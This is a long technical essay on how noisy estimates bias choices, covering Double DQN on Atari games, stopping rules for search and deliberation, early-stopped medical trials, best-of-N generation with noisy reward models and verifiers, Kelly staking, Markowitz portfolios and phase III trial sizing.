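| Test | DQN, median | Double DQN, median | DQN, mean | Double DQN, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual starting positions | 93.5% | 114.7% | 241.1% | 330.3% |
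| Positions from human games | 47.5% | 88.4% | 122.0% | 273.1% |

The two programs differed only in how they valued later choices, so this is strong evidence that DQN's way of valuing them was hurting its play. The results also suggest that the harm varies from game to game. In the first test, Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games, lower in 18 and the same in one. Some of the differences were small, but in Centipede the score fell from 63% with DQN to 21% with Double DQN. In Pong, DQN played optimally even though it slightly overestimated its prospects.

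### When overestimation helps a program learn

The results are mixed partly because these programs choose their own experience. A program that overestimates an action will try it more often and learn more about it. In *Maxmin Q-learning*, Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) tested whether this helps or hurts in a problem with a single early choice. Going right ends the game with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a choice of eight actions, each giving a random reward drawn uniformly from the same range, which extends 1 above and below the average.

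When that average was 0.1, going left was better, and ordinary Q-learning learned this fastest. Double Q-learning, the method that Double DQN adapts, underestimated the left side so much that it settled on the wrong policy. When the average was −0.1, going right was better. All the methods eventually learned this, but double Q-learning did so fastest. Overestimation therefore sped up learning when the noisy region was worth exploring and slowed it down when it wasn't.

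As with the unfamiliar options considered earlier, only an agent that can try again gets this benefit. A company that buys only one laboratory discovers its mistake after it has paid, too late to choose differently.

Lan and colleagues propose a method that lets the user adjust the bias. The program keeps several sets of estimates, takes the lowest estimate for each action, and picks the action whose lowest estimate is highest. Using more sets lowers the estimated value. With eight equally good actions and errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, their formula gives an average error (before discounting) of 0.78 with one set, 0.13 with three and −0.06 with four. In seven simple games, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including Double DQN. But the researchers chose the number of sets separately for each game, and a user wouldn't know in advance whether the noisy parts of a new problem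 were good or bad.

Taking the maximum also has the advantage of speed. In an experiment in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025), noisy estimates led Q-learning to settle on values that were too high, but it settled faster than a method that averages over the actions the current policy would take. The paper proposes starting with the maximum and moving gradually to the average.

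### Whether less overestimation means better policies

Double DQN removes only part of the overestimation, because its second network is an older copy of the first and tends to share its errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two sets of estimates and used each to evaluate the actions chosen using the other. Across 57 Atari games, this method overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 and played better in 47, and its overall score was 31% higher.

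In the main version, the two sets of estimates shared most of one neural network. To make them more independent, the researchers then gave each set its own network. Overestimation fell so far that the program often underestimated, but its advantage over Double DQN shrank to 23%. In a test on 11 games, they also trained each set on separate data. This reduced overestimation again, but scores fell slightly for the shared network and substantially for the separate ones. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that less overestimation does not necessarily mean better play. Separating the estimates also leaves each set with less to learn from, which can hurt play more than the overestimation did.

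Other recent results still support some control of overestimation. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) describes a method that discards the highest predicted values before each update, and removing this step made it perform much worse. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) introduces a method that overestimates less than DQN in every game tested, and notes that such reductions have historically accompanied better and more stable performance. This correlation can't show how much of the improvement comes from the lower estimates, since new methods usually change several things at once.

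Overestimation may also do harm without changing the order of the options. According to *A Tutorial* (2025), which explains the theory of offline learning, overestimation can be harmless for exploration in programs that keep collecting data, but it can also make the numbers inside a neural network grow out of control until the network loses its ability to learn. This may have caused some of the damage in games like Asterix. The tutorial mentions research in which rescaling the network's internal signals, or periodically resetting parts of it, showed potential to replace deliberately low estimates. These remedies address instability in neural networks, so they wouldn't help a ministry or a company that had compared its branches by their highest estimates.

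## Deciding when to stop searching or deliberating

An agent that compares options also has to decide when to stop comparing and choose. A firm could always interview one more applicant, and a chess program could always calculate one more line. This decision also depends on the estimated value of a later choice, because the agent has to compare choosing now with choosing after more work. Overestimation can affect both sides, so the agent may stop too early or too late.

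### The metalevel decision problem

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, separate the choice of an action from the choice of what to work out beforehand, which they call the metalevel decision problem. A computation is anything that gives the agent evidence about an option's value, such as a simulated game or a test of a product sample. Each computation costs c. When the agent stops, it takes the option with the highest posterior mean. If it stops after N computations, its net payoff is on average

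(highest posterior mean after N computations) − cN.

The best policy maximizes the average of this amount. Evidence is worth gathering only if it might change the agent's choice, since otherwise the agent loses c and takes the same option.

Hay and colleagues prove that the average number of computations under the best policy can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by c. For example, if ten options have independent true values with m = 0 and τ = 1, and the agent has no estimates yet, learning all ten true values would be worth 1.54 on average. With c = 0.2, the best policy therefore makes at most 7.7 computations on average. A longer deliberation isn't necessarily a mistake, because even the best policy may make many more computations in a particular case if the evidence keeps returning to a near tie in which one more test still seems worthwhile.

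The naive agent uses raw estimates instead of posterior means. This inflates the value of stopping now, but it can also inflate what the agent expects to gain by continuing. Whether the agent stops too early or too late depends on which is inflated more.

### Searching for an option that meets a target

Suppose a company tells its buyer to assess machines one at a time and take the first one worth at least 1. The machines' true values have mean m = 0 and standard deviation τ = 1, and the errors in the buyer's estimates have standard deviation σ = 1. A naive buyer takes the first machine with an estimate above 1. A corrected buyer waits for an estimate above 2, the same shifted threshold t' used when deciding whether to act at all.

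The naive buyer stops after an average of 4.2 machines and the corrected buyer after 12.7. The naive buyer estimates the chosen machine's value at 1.83 on average, but its true value averages 0.92, so it typically falls short of the target. The corrected buyer's machine is worth 1.32 on average.

The naive buyer therefore stops too early. As in the decision whether to act, the error would reverse if a typical machine were better than the target, but that is unlikely in most searches.

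The mistake also depends on the target being a true value. If the company wants a machine as good as one it assessed last year, and has only an equally noisy estimate of that machine's value, the buyer can safely compare the two raw estimates, because correcting both would not change which is higher.

### Drawing fresh candidates at a cost

Often there is no fixed target, and the agent stops when further search no longer seems worth the cost. The economist Martin Weitzman solved this problem in the 1970s. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, describe his solution for an agent that can draw any number of candidates from the same distribution, at a cost of c each, and keep the best. If the best candidate so far is worth z, another draw worth X improves on it by X − z if X is higher, and by nothing otherwise. The agent should stop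 once it has a candidate worth at least the reservation value, which is the z at which the average improvement equals the cost:

E[max(X − z, 0)] = c.

Suppose m = 0, τ = σ = 1 and c = 0.2. The naive agent applies this rule to its raw estimates, which have a standard deviation of √2. If p is the chance that a normal variable with that standard deviation exceeds z, the average improvement is

√2 × φ(z/√2) − z × p,

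where φ is the standard normal density. Setting this equal to 0.2 gives z = 1.00 and p = 0.24, so the naive agent draws 4.2 candidates on average.

The corrected agent applies the rule to posterior means, which have a standard deviation of only 1/√2. Its reservation value is 0.18, which a candidate reaches if its raw estimate is at least 0.37. The probability of this is 0.40, so the corrected agent draws 2.5 candidates on average.

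Under Weitzman's rule, the net value an agent expects from the search equals its reservation value, z, because the estimate it accepts averages z + c/p and the search costs c/p on average. The naive agent therefore expects a net gain of 1.00. The candidate it accepts has an average estimate of 1.83 but an average true value of 0.92, and the search costs 0.83 on average, so the agent gains only 0.08. The corrected agent accepts a candidate worth 0.69 on average after a search that costs 0.50, for a gain of 0.18. The naive agent finds better candidates, but its extra searching costs more than the improvement is worth.

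The table gives the results for other costs. It assumes that an agent can also decline to search, which is worth 0.

| Cost per draw | Naive agent's average draws | Net value it expects | Net value it gets | Corrected agent's average draws | Net value it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 2.00 | 0.68 | 7.2 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 1.53 | 0.41 | 4.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 2.5 | 0.18 |
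| 0.3 | 3.1 | 0.64 | −0.14 | 0 | 0 |

The naive agent searches too long because it counts noise as prospective gain. Half of the variance in its estimates comes from error, and some of the high estimates it hopes to draw will be high only for that reason. Correcting the estimates multiplies every difference between candidates by k, and so multiplies the average improvement from another draw by k too. In terms of raw estimates, the corrected agent's rule is therefore

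E[max(V − z, 0)] = c/k.

With k = 0.5, the naive agent searches as a corrected agent would if each draw cost half as much. This argument doesn't depend on the prior mean, so once a search has begun, the naive agent tends to search too long whether typical candidates are good or bad.

The naive buyer in the previous example also stopped at the first estimate above 1, after 4.2 draws on average. Stopping there was too early for a buyer who needed a machine worth 1.0, but it is too late for an agent that pays 0.2 per draw and only wants the highest net value.

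### Re-examining the leading option

An agent can also spend more effort on the option it already prefers. Suppose a well-understood default is worth 1.0 and a new option has an estimate of 2.2, with m = 0 and τ = σ = 1. The new option's posterior mean is 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Both agents prefer the new option, but the default has a 44% chance of being better.

An examination that reveals the new option's true value would be worth 0.23 to the corrected agent, because the agent could return to the default if the result was bad. If doing the examination reduces the agent's total value by 0.1, the corrected agent still does it and gains a net 0.13 on average. The naive agent thinks the new option is ahead by 1.2 and expects the examination to confirm this, so it skips the examination and stops too early. Even a second study as noisy as the first would be worth 0.12 to the corrected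 agent, provided its error was independent of the first study's error.

Hay and colleagues prove a more general result that helps explain this mistake. When one option has a known value, further deliberation is worthwhile only if that value falls within a certain range that includes the highest posterior mean among the other options. If the agent overestimates its leading option, the known value can seem too low for further deliberation to be worthwhile.

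A less extreme naive agent might account for its estimate's standard error of 1 but leave the estimate uncorrected, treating the new option's value as equally likely to lie above or below 2.2. It would see a 12% chance that the default was better and value the examination at 0.06, so it would also decline to give up 0.1 for it. But when the options look nearly equal, this agent overvalues the examination. If the new option's estimate were 1.2, it would give up as much as 0.31 for an examination that the corrected agent values at only 0.13.

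### Stopping early because of short-sightedness

An agent with perfectly corrected estimates may still stop too early if it looks only one step ahead. Hay and colleagues call this the myopic policy. It compares stopping now with doing exactly one more computation, even though it may take several to change which option the agent prefers.

Suppose one treatment is known to succeed 70% of the time, and a new treatment's success rate could be anything from 0% to 100% with equal probability. After s successes in n tests, the new treatment's posterior mean is (s + 1)/(n + 2). It starts at 50%, and one success would raise it only to 67%, so no single test can change the choice and the myopic agent stops at once. Two successes in a row, which happen a third of the time, would raise it to 75%, so a plan to test once and then again after a success would improve the average success rate by about 1.7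 percentage points. If we subtract half a point for the burden of each test, the plan loses 0.75 points on average and is still worth carrying out.

The remedy here is to look further ahead. Shrinking the estimates wouldn't help, because they are already posterior means. In a simulation with 25 options, Hay and colleagues found that the myopic policy, which considers only one further test, soon reached a point where no single test could change its choice. A policy that considered any number of further tests, but only on one option at a time, did much better.

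Myopia can't explain why the naive agent searches too long for new candidates. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy continues whenever the myopic policy does, so myopia can only make an agent stop too early. In Weitzman's problem with identical candidates, myopia doesn't cause early stopping either, because looking one draw ahead already gives the best rule.

Hay and colleagues used raw averages when they applied their theory to the board game Go, for which they had no prior. Their program estimated the value of each move from simulated games. It stopped simulating when an upper limit on the value of another simulation fell below a set threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against a standard method.

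This shows that a stopping rule can work well with uncorrected estimates. But the upper limit made the program less likely to stop early, and the researchers chose the cost setting that won the most games. Tuning a rule on actual results can offset a consistent error in the estimates, even if nobody has measured the error. The experiment also doesn't show whether posterior means would have done better.

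### Medical trials that stop early

Researchers running a long medical trial often examine the results before it ends. If the new treatment already looks much better than the old one, they may stop the trial so that other patients can have it. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* (Briel, Lane and colleagues, 2009) explains that such a rule tends to stop a trial when chance has pushed the apparent benefit to a "random high". On average, the results of trials stopped this way overstate the benefit.

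Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials of drugs for preventing events such as heart attacks and strokes. They modelled the trials on a real one that had about 500 patients and stopped early. The prior came from eight experienced drug reviewers, who expected half of new drugs to have no effect, 39% to prevent about 15% of events, 6% to prevent far more, and 5% to do harm. Each simulated trial had one interim analysis, halfway through, and stopped if the benefit was at least 2.782 standard errors from zero.

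About 5% of the trials stopped early. In these trials, the median observed reduction in risk was 55%, but the median true reduction was 39%. Liu and Garrison put the true benefit at roughly two thirds of the observed one. But only 0.6% of the trials that stopped did so in favour of a harmful drug.

Running the trials to their planned end reduced the overestimate but didn't remove it. Among completed trials that found a significant benefit, the median overestimate was 5 percentage points, compared with 15 for the trials that stopped early. For very large trials that stopped early, it was 2 points. The overestimate depended most on the number of events, such as heart attacks, and a trial needed about 250 of them to keep it below 5 points.

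Raising the stopping threshold from 2 to 3 standard errors reduced the median overestimate only from 15.7 to 14.5 points. Changing the prior had a larger effect. When Liu and Garrison assumed that fewer drugs worked, the overestimate rose to 24 points.

Real trials show a similar pattern. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early with 424 that addressed the same 63 questions but did not stop early. Reviewers who couldn't see the results judged which trials were similar enough to compare. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. For example, if the other trials found that a treatment reduced risk by 20%, the stopped trials would typically report a reduction of about 43%.

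The gap was largest in trials with few events. The ratio was 0.37 for trials that stopped with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 for those with 200 to 500, and 0.88 for those with more than 500. Once Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of events, using a formal stopping rule made no significant difference to the gap.

### Whether it was wrong to stop

An inflated result doesn't show that the researchers should have continued the trial. If a drug is cheap and safe, it is worth using whether it prevents 55% of heart attacks or 39%, so a committee that corrects the estimate might stop the trial at the same point as one that doesn't. But if the drug also causes serious bleeding, and doctors should prescribe it only if it prevents at least 45% of heart attacks, a committee using the inflated estimate would stop and recommend it, while one using the corrected estimate would not.

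Continuing a trial is also a way of re-examining the leading option. One drawback is that some patients keep receiving the worse treatment. The harm to them can be severe if the disease is fatal and the new treatment works.

Several statisticians wrote to the journal to dispute Bassler and colleagues' comparison. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, argued that the two groups of trials were bound to differ, because a trial was in the stopped group only if its results were good. They compared this to running a trial and then moving every patient who did well into the treatment group. Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes added that comparing stopped trials with the rest is like comparing trials that found large effects with trials that found small ones. They thought readers should shrink a surprising result from a single trial, and that averaging it with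 results from other trials on the same question does this automatically.

The objection is sound, because leaving out the stopped trials removes results that chance had pushed upwards and can make the remaining average too low. Bassler and colleagues also compared the stopped trials with an average that included them, which gave a ratio of 0.85 instead of 0.71. That comparison may understate the problem, because the inflated results are part of the average. In earlier work that Briel and colleagues cite, stopped trials supplied more than 40% of the weight in over a third of the averages that included them. The true ratio probably lies between the two, so the overestimate is real but may be only about half as large as the main comparison suggests.

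Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that trials that stop early tend to overestimate benefits, but thought this should have little effect on whether to stop them. Statisticians can correct the estimate afterwards, and continuing to give patients an inferior treatment just to measure more precisely how much worse it is could be unethical. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney gave the example of a trial that compared radiotherapy plus chemotherapy with radiotherapy alone for cancer of the oesophagus. The trial stopped recruiting after only 90 patients, when the difference was already large. In the final results, 30% of patients given both treatments were alive after three years, compared with none of those given radiotherapy alone.

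Mueller, Montori and colleagues, in *Ethical issues in stopping randomized trials early because of apparent benefit*, see serious ethical problems with early stopping itself. In their reply to letters, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori say that future patients also have a claim to accurate information, especially when a treatment has important harms or when alternatives exist. In those cases, they consider early stopping ethically problematic if the trial has had fewer than about 500 events. Stopping early can also discourage further trials, and researchers who do run another may make it too small because they expect too large an effect.

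These positions are more compatible than they seem. When no plausible correction for overestimation would change the recommendation, only the estimated benefit is wrong, and shrinking it is enough. When the recommendation depends on the size of the benefit, a committee that corrects for overestimation would have more reason to continue than one that doesn't.

It is unclear how often real trials fall into the second group. The simulation found few harmful drugs, but it considered only the outcome each drug was meant to prevent, not its side effects. For 39 of the 63 questions in the comparison of real trials, the trials that hadn't stopped early showed no significant benefit. Including the trials that had stopped early reduced that number to 16. A lack of significance doesn't show that a treatment is useless, but these figures are less reassuring than the simulation.

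### Stopping rules for repeated generation

Language models give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. In a common method called best-of-N, a program generates N responses, scores each with a reward model (a program trained to predict which responses people will prefer) and returns the highest-scoring one. Each response takes computing time to generate, so a fixed N is wasteful when a good response comes early.

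Kalayci and colleagues treat each new response as a draw in Weitzman's problem. The distribution of scores isn't known in advance, so their program generates a minimum number of responses, estimates how high further scores are likely to go and calculates a reservation value. It sets this value on the high side while it has little data, and stops once the best response reaches it. Because scores for different questions aren't comparable, the program converts each score into an estimated chance that a user would accept the response, which is 100% for any response that scores as well as the top 1%.

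The researchers tested the method on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models. It matched the estimated acceptance rate of best-of-N with 15 to 35% fewer responses, and the reduction was largest when the required quality was high. When both methods generated the same average number of responses, the new method usually found the higher-scoring response in more than 54% of comparisons.

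All these results use the reward model's score as the measure of quality. The comparison with best-of-N is probably still informative because both methods choose by the same score. If true quality rises linearly with the score, two methods with equal average scores also produce equally good responses on average. But if the score contains error, neither method's expected quality is accurate, and the new method also stops at the wrong point.

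When the program weighs quality against cost, noise in the score makes it generate too many responses. In the example of fresh candidates, correcting the estimates cut the number of draws by about 40%, a larger saving than Kalayci and colleagues achieved over best-of-N. The effect's size depends on k, which they didn't measure. If quality and noise are normally distributed, k is the square of the correlation between scores and true quality, so a correlation of 0.7 gives a k of about 0.5. Someone could estimate k by having people rate a sample of responses, then replace c with c/k.

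Kalayci and colleagues also describe a version in which the user sets a target acceptance rate instead of a cost. If the user wants that level of true quality, noise makes the program stop too early. With k = 0.5, a response that scores at the 99th percentile is on average only as good as one at the 95th percentile of true quality. The researchers noticed that this version tended to stop prematurely and adjusted their estimate of the top scores to prevent it, but the adjustment allows for having seen too few scores, not for errors in the scores.

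Reward models can also make systematic mistakes, such as preferring long responses. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, a 2026 survey, warns that choosing the highest-scoring response can then exploit these mistakes, so that generating more responses eventually makes the chosen one worse. The survey describes choosing the number of responses to maximize expected usefulness within a budget, which requires some knowledge of how usefulness depends on the score. Adjusting c can't solve the problem if the highest scores belong to bad responses, because the program would still choose such a response whenever it found one.

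### Allowing for a checker's mistakes

Some recent work models these errors directly, mostly for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. The program generates answers until a verifier, such as another language model, accepts one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that an accepted answer is wrong:

(1 − α) × ε / ρ,

where α is the share of generated answers that are right, ε is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and ρ is the share of all answers that it accepts.

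Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If half the generated answers are right, only about 5% of accepted answers are wrong. If the question is so hard that only 1% are right, 83% of accepted answers are wrong. A long run of rejections suggests that the question is hard, so an answer that passes after many attempts deserves less trust than one that passes immediately. When human experts checked accepted answers, the share of wrong ones increased with the number of attempts. Language models asked to do the same check underestimated that share.

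A fixed acceptance threshold can still work well if someone tunes it against known answers. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) describes a program that returns the first answer whose verifier score exceeds a threshold. On an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, this program needed only about two answers per question to be more accurate than a method based on majority voting was with any number. The researchers measured the true accuracy of a range of thresholds, so a user could choose one that allowed for the verifier's mistakes on similar questions.

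Checking the leading answer again can help, but only if the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that repeated checks of the same answer are not independent. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers. If its mistakes were independent, taking the majority of three checks would reduce this to 2.8%. Suppose instead that for one in eight wrong answers, the verifier accepts the answer 80% of the time, and that it never accepts the others. The average is still 10%, but the majority vote accepts 11.2%. *VStress* (2026) therefore recommends considering which errors the verifiers share, because a less accurate second verifier can be more useful than a more accurate one that makes the same mistakes as the first.

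Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, study programs that keep revising a single plan. Their rule uses the verifier's votes to calculate b, the probability that the current plan is valid, allowing for how often the verifier accepts bad plans and rejects good ones. It also allows for the chance α that a revision fixes a bad plan and the chance β that it breaks a good one. (This α is not the one in the previous formula.) The expected gain from another revision is

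(1 − b)α − bβ,

so the program should stop once b reaches α/(α + β).

If α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the program should stop once b reaches 0.75. Suppose the verifier accepts 70% of valid plans and 40% of invalid ones. If it accepts a plan that had a 50% chance of being valid, that chance rises to 64%, so another revision is still worthwhile. If it rejects a plan that had a 90% chance, the chance falls only to 82%, so the program should keep the plan. A program that stopped only when the verifier accepted a plan would stop too early in the first case and too late in the second.

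In a test on school mathematics problems under deliberately difficult conditions, this rule produced valid final answers 60.6 percentage points more often than always revising five times, with fewer than one revision on average. Always revising five times is a weak baseline in such conditions, since Wu and colleagues found cases where revisions broke almost 94% of valid plans. The result is therefore better evidence that ignoring these errors can be very harmful than that this rule is the best way to handle them.

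The rule needs up to 300 labelled examples of plans before and after revision, and it assumes that repeated checks are independent. If the verifier can barely tell good plans from bad ones, small errors in these measurements can reverse the decision. In that case, Wu and colleagues suggest keeping the current plan unless a new one wins by a clear margin. Their rule also evaluates only the next revision, so, like the myopic policy, it can stop too early even when its estimate of b is correct.

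## Deciding how much to commit to the chosen option

After choosing an option, an agent often has to decide how much money, time or effort to put into it. The payoff then depends on that amount as well as the option, so an overestimate can do harm even if the agent chose the best option available. It can lead the agent to commit too much or too little. An investor who overestimates an asset's return will invest too much in it. Large effects take fewer patients to detect than small ones, so a medical researcher who overestimates a treatment's effect will make the trial too small.

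### Staking too much

Suppose an investor keeps a fraction f of their wealth in a risky asset and the rest in cash. The asset's expected return is μ more than that of cash, and its returns have variance s². (This s measures how much the returns vary, while σ still measures the error in the investor's estimate of μ.) Compared with holding only cash, the investor's wealth grows faster in the long run by about

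μf − s²f²/2.

The first term is the average gain. The second is the growth lost to volatility because gains and losses compound. For example, someone who gains 50% and then loses 50% ends up with 75% of what they started with. The Kelly criterion, which dates from 1956, is to choose the stake that makes wealth grow fastest. That stake is f = μ/s², which gives a growth rate of μ²/(2s²).

If the investor overestimates μ by a fraction b, the stake becomes (1 + b)μ/s². Putting this into the formula gives a growth of

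(1 − b²) × μ²/(2s²).

An investor who overestimates the return by 50% gets 75% of the best possible growth. One who overestimates it by 100% gets no growth, and one who overestimates it by more loses money in the long run. The table shows this for an asset with a true expected return of 8% a year above cash and a standard deviation of 40%.

| Estimated return | Stake | Yearly growth above cash |
|---|---|---|
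| 4% | 25% of wealth | 1.5% |
| 8% (correct) | 50% | 2% |
| 12% | 75% | 1.5% |
| 16% | 100% | 0 |
| 20% | 125% (with borrowed money) | −2.5% |

Small errors do little harm, and a 10% overestimate loses the investor only 1% of the growth. An underestimate does as much harm as an overestimate of the same size, but at worst it keeps the investor out of the market, whereas the harm from an overestimate has no limit. An investor who picks the best-looking of many assets is also more likely to overestimate that asset than to underestimate it.

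*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) derives a similar result for bets at even odds, where the gambler's chance of winning is slightly above one half. Growth again falls with the square of the error. The paper's formula implies that a gambler who bets only when the bet looks favourable will lose on average unless their true advantage is at least 0.84 times the standard error of their estimate.

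Agents correct such mistakes slowly through experience. For the asset in the table, the average return over T years has a standard error of 40%/√T. An investor who believed the expected return was 16% would need about 100 years of data before the gap between 16% and 8% reached two standard errors.

### Correcting the stake

A corrected investor replaces the estimate V with its posterior mean. If the prior mean is zero, so that a typical asset is expected to do no better than cash, the posterior mean is kV and the corrected stake is kV/s². The naive investor stakes V/s², and so gets an average growth of

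(k − ½) × V²/s².

The naive investor's growth is positive only if k is above ½. With k = 0.8, it is 94% of the corrected investor's growth. With k = ½, it is zero, and with k = 0.2, the naive investor loses 15 times as much as the corrected investor gains. The number of assets on the list doesn't change these ratios, but a longer list tends to produce a higher V, which makes both gains and losses larger.

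Many investors stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, often half. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) points out that staking a fraction k of the Kelly amount on a raw estimate is the same as staking the full Kelly amount on the posterior mean, where k is the shrinkage factor. Half-Kelly is therefore the right correction when k is ½. But an investor who shrinks the estimate and then stakes half the Kelly amount makes the same correction twice. With k = ½, this investor stakes half of what they should and gives up a quarter of the growth.

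If the investor doesn't know k, a smaller stake protects against overestimating the chance of winning and gives up little growth if the estimate is right. *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) uses the example of a bet at even odds with a 52% chance of winning. The Kelly stake is 4% of wealth, and two thirds of that is about 2.7%. If the chance is 52%, the smaller stake gives up 11% of the growth. If the chance is only 51%, the full stake brings no growth, while the smaller one still brings 89% of the best possible growth.

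### Portfolios that magnify errors

An investor has to decide how much to put into each asset. The standard method, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, calculates the portfolio with the best trade-off between expected return and variance. It needs estimates of each asset's expected return and variance, and of the correlations between assets. In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Michaud (1989) argued that the method's major problem is that it tends to maximize the effects of errors in these estimates. He warned that it can do worse than putting the same amount into every asset.

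*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives an extreme example. Two assets both have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's expected return at 9%, the method puts 635% of the investor's wealth into it. To pay for this, the investor borrows and sells (shorts) an amount of the second asset worth 535% of their wealth. The investor expects a return of 14.4%, but the true expected return is still 8%, and the standard deviation rises from 20% to 26%.

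Shrinking both estimates halfway towards their average wouldn't help much. The method would still put 343% into the first asset, because two assets that move almost identically seem to offer a nearly riskless profit from any difference in their returns. An investor with a sensible prior would assume that such similar assets have almost the same expected return.

A ban on short selling would remove nearly all the harm. The investor would put 100% into the first asset, which has the same expected return as the best portfolio and almost the same risk. The harm in this example comes from the size of the positions, since picking one of two nearly identical assets is harmless.

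*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) examined how much estimation error matters in practice by comparing 14 portfolio methods, many designed to reduce its effects, with equal weighting on seven sets of monthly returns. In the main tests, the researchers calculated each portfolio from the previous 120 months of data, recorded its return in the following month, then moved forward a month and repeated the process. The table gives the 2006 draft's results for the uncorrected Markowitz method, using the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above cash divided by the standard deviation.

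| Assets | Markowitz method with hindsight | Equal weights | Markowitz method using past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| International stock indexes | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.07 |
| US stocks grouped by size and value, with four market factors | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The figures with hindsight are inflated because the method set its weights using the same returns it was scored on. Comparing the last two columns is fairer, and equal weighting did better there in all three cases.

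None of the 14 methods was consistently better than equal weighting. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the uncorrected method would need more than 3,000 months of data to beat equal weighting for a portfolio of 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months for 50 assets. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. Errors in expected returns did much more damage than errors in variances and correlations.

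A standard shrinkage method was only slightly better than the uncorrected one, because its portfolios were still extreme. Methods that both ignored the estimated returns and banned short selling did better. This fits the example of the two similar assets, where a moderate correction still left very large stakes, but limiting them worked well.

An investor who corrects for overestimation would weight assets roughly equally if the assets had similar risks and the data gave almost no evidence about which would earn more. Equal weighting isn't always right, though, and DeMiguel and colleagues said they weren't recommending it.

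### Replies to the case for equal weights

In 2006 Kritzman dismissed the idea that these methods maximize error as hype, using one example with eight similar country indexes and another with four very different assets. In a short reply, *Comment on*, Michaud (2019) simulated an investor with only 60 months of data on Kritzman's assets. For the eight indexes, the optimized portfolios had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.30, compared with 0.35 for equal weights and 0.37 for a portfolio that used the correct values. For the four different assets, optimizing and equal weighting did about equally well. Michaud runs a company with its own alternative to the Markowitz method, so he isn't neutral, but his result for similar assets agrees with that of DeMiguel and colleagues.

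*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the 2009 study with data up to 2023. Again, no method beat equal weights on every set of assets. But individual methods had significantly higher Sharpe ratios in 19 of 72 comparisons, up from 5 in the original study. Chance would produce about 7 at the 10% significance level they used. Gelmini and Uberti think the improvement is probably due to more volatile markets. Methods also won more often when they could use all earlier data instead of only the last 120 months, as expected if estimation error was holding them back.

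Other researchers have proposed methods that they say beat equal weights. For example, Li reports in a doctoral working paper that a strategy did significantly better than both equal weights and the raw Markowitz-type rule it is based on, using data that were not used to calculate the portfolios. The optimizer's curse is a reason to be cautious about such claims in general, because if researchers tried many methods and published the best, its advantage will tend to shrink on new data.

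### Making a trial too small

Drug companies usually test a new drug in a fairly small phase II trial and then, if the results are promising, in a much larger phase III trial. The phase II result often determines how many patients the phase III trial will have. For trials that compare how soon patients die or get worse, Erdmann, Kirchner and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal designs for phase II/III drug development programs*, give the standard formula for the number of events (such as deaths) that a trial needs:

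4(z₁ + z₂)²/θ².

Here θ, the size of the drug's effect, is the negative logarithm of the hazard ratio, which is the rate of events among patients on the drug divided by the rate among the others. The value z₁ depends on how strict the significance test is, and z₂ depends on the trial's power, which is its chance of a significant result if the effect is θ. For the usual test and a power of 90%, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 1.28.

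A drug that cuts the event rate by a quarter has a hazard ratio of 0.75 and an effect of 0.29, so the trial needs 508 events. If the company overestimates the effect by 20%, it plans for only 353, or 69% of what it needs. The trial's power is then

Φ((z₁ + z₂)/1.2 − z₁) = Φ(0.74) = 77%.

The table gives the results for other errors.

| Error in the estimated effect | Events planned, as a share of those needed | Actual power |
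|---|---|---|
| 20% too low | 156% | 98% |
| None | 100% | 90% |
| 10% too high | 83% | 84% |
| 20% too high | 69% | 77% |
| 50% too high | 44% | 58% |
| 100% too high | 25% | 37% |

Large overestimates are plausible because phase II trials are small. *Design, power, and alpha levels in randomized phase II oncology trials* reports a median of 100 patients across 186 cancer trials. If 70 of 100 patients have an event, the standard error of the estimated effect is 0.24, nearly as large as the true effect of 0.29 in the example. Suppose the company goes ahead to phase III only if the estimated hazard ratio is below 0.8. When a drug with this true effect passes, its estimated effect is on average 53% too high. A phase III trial planned from an estimate that far off would have only 56% power.

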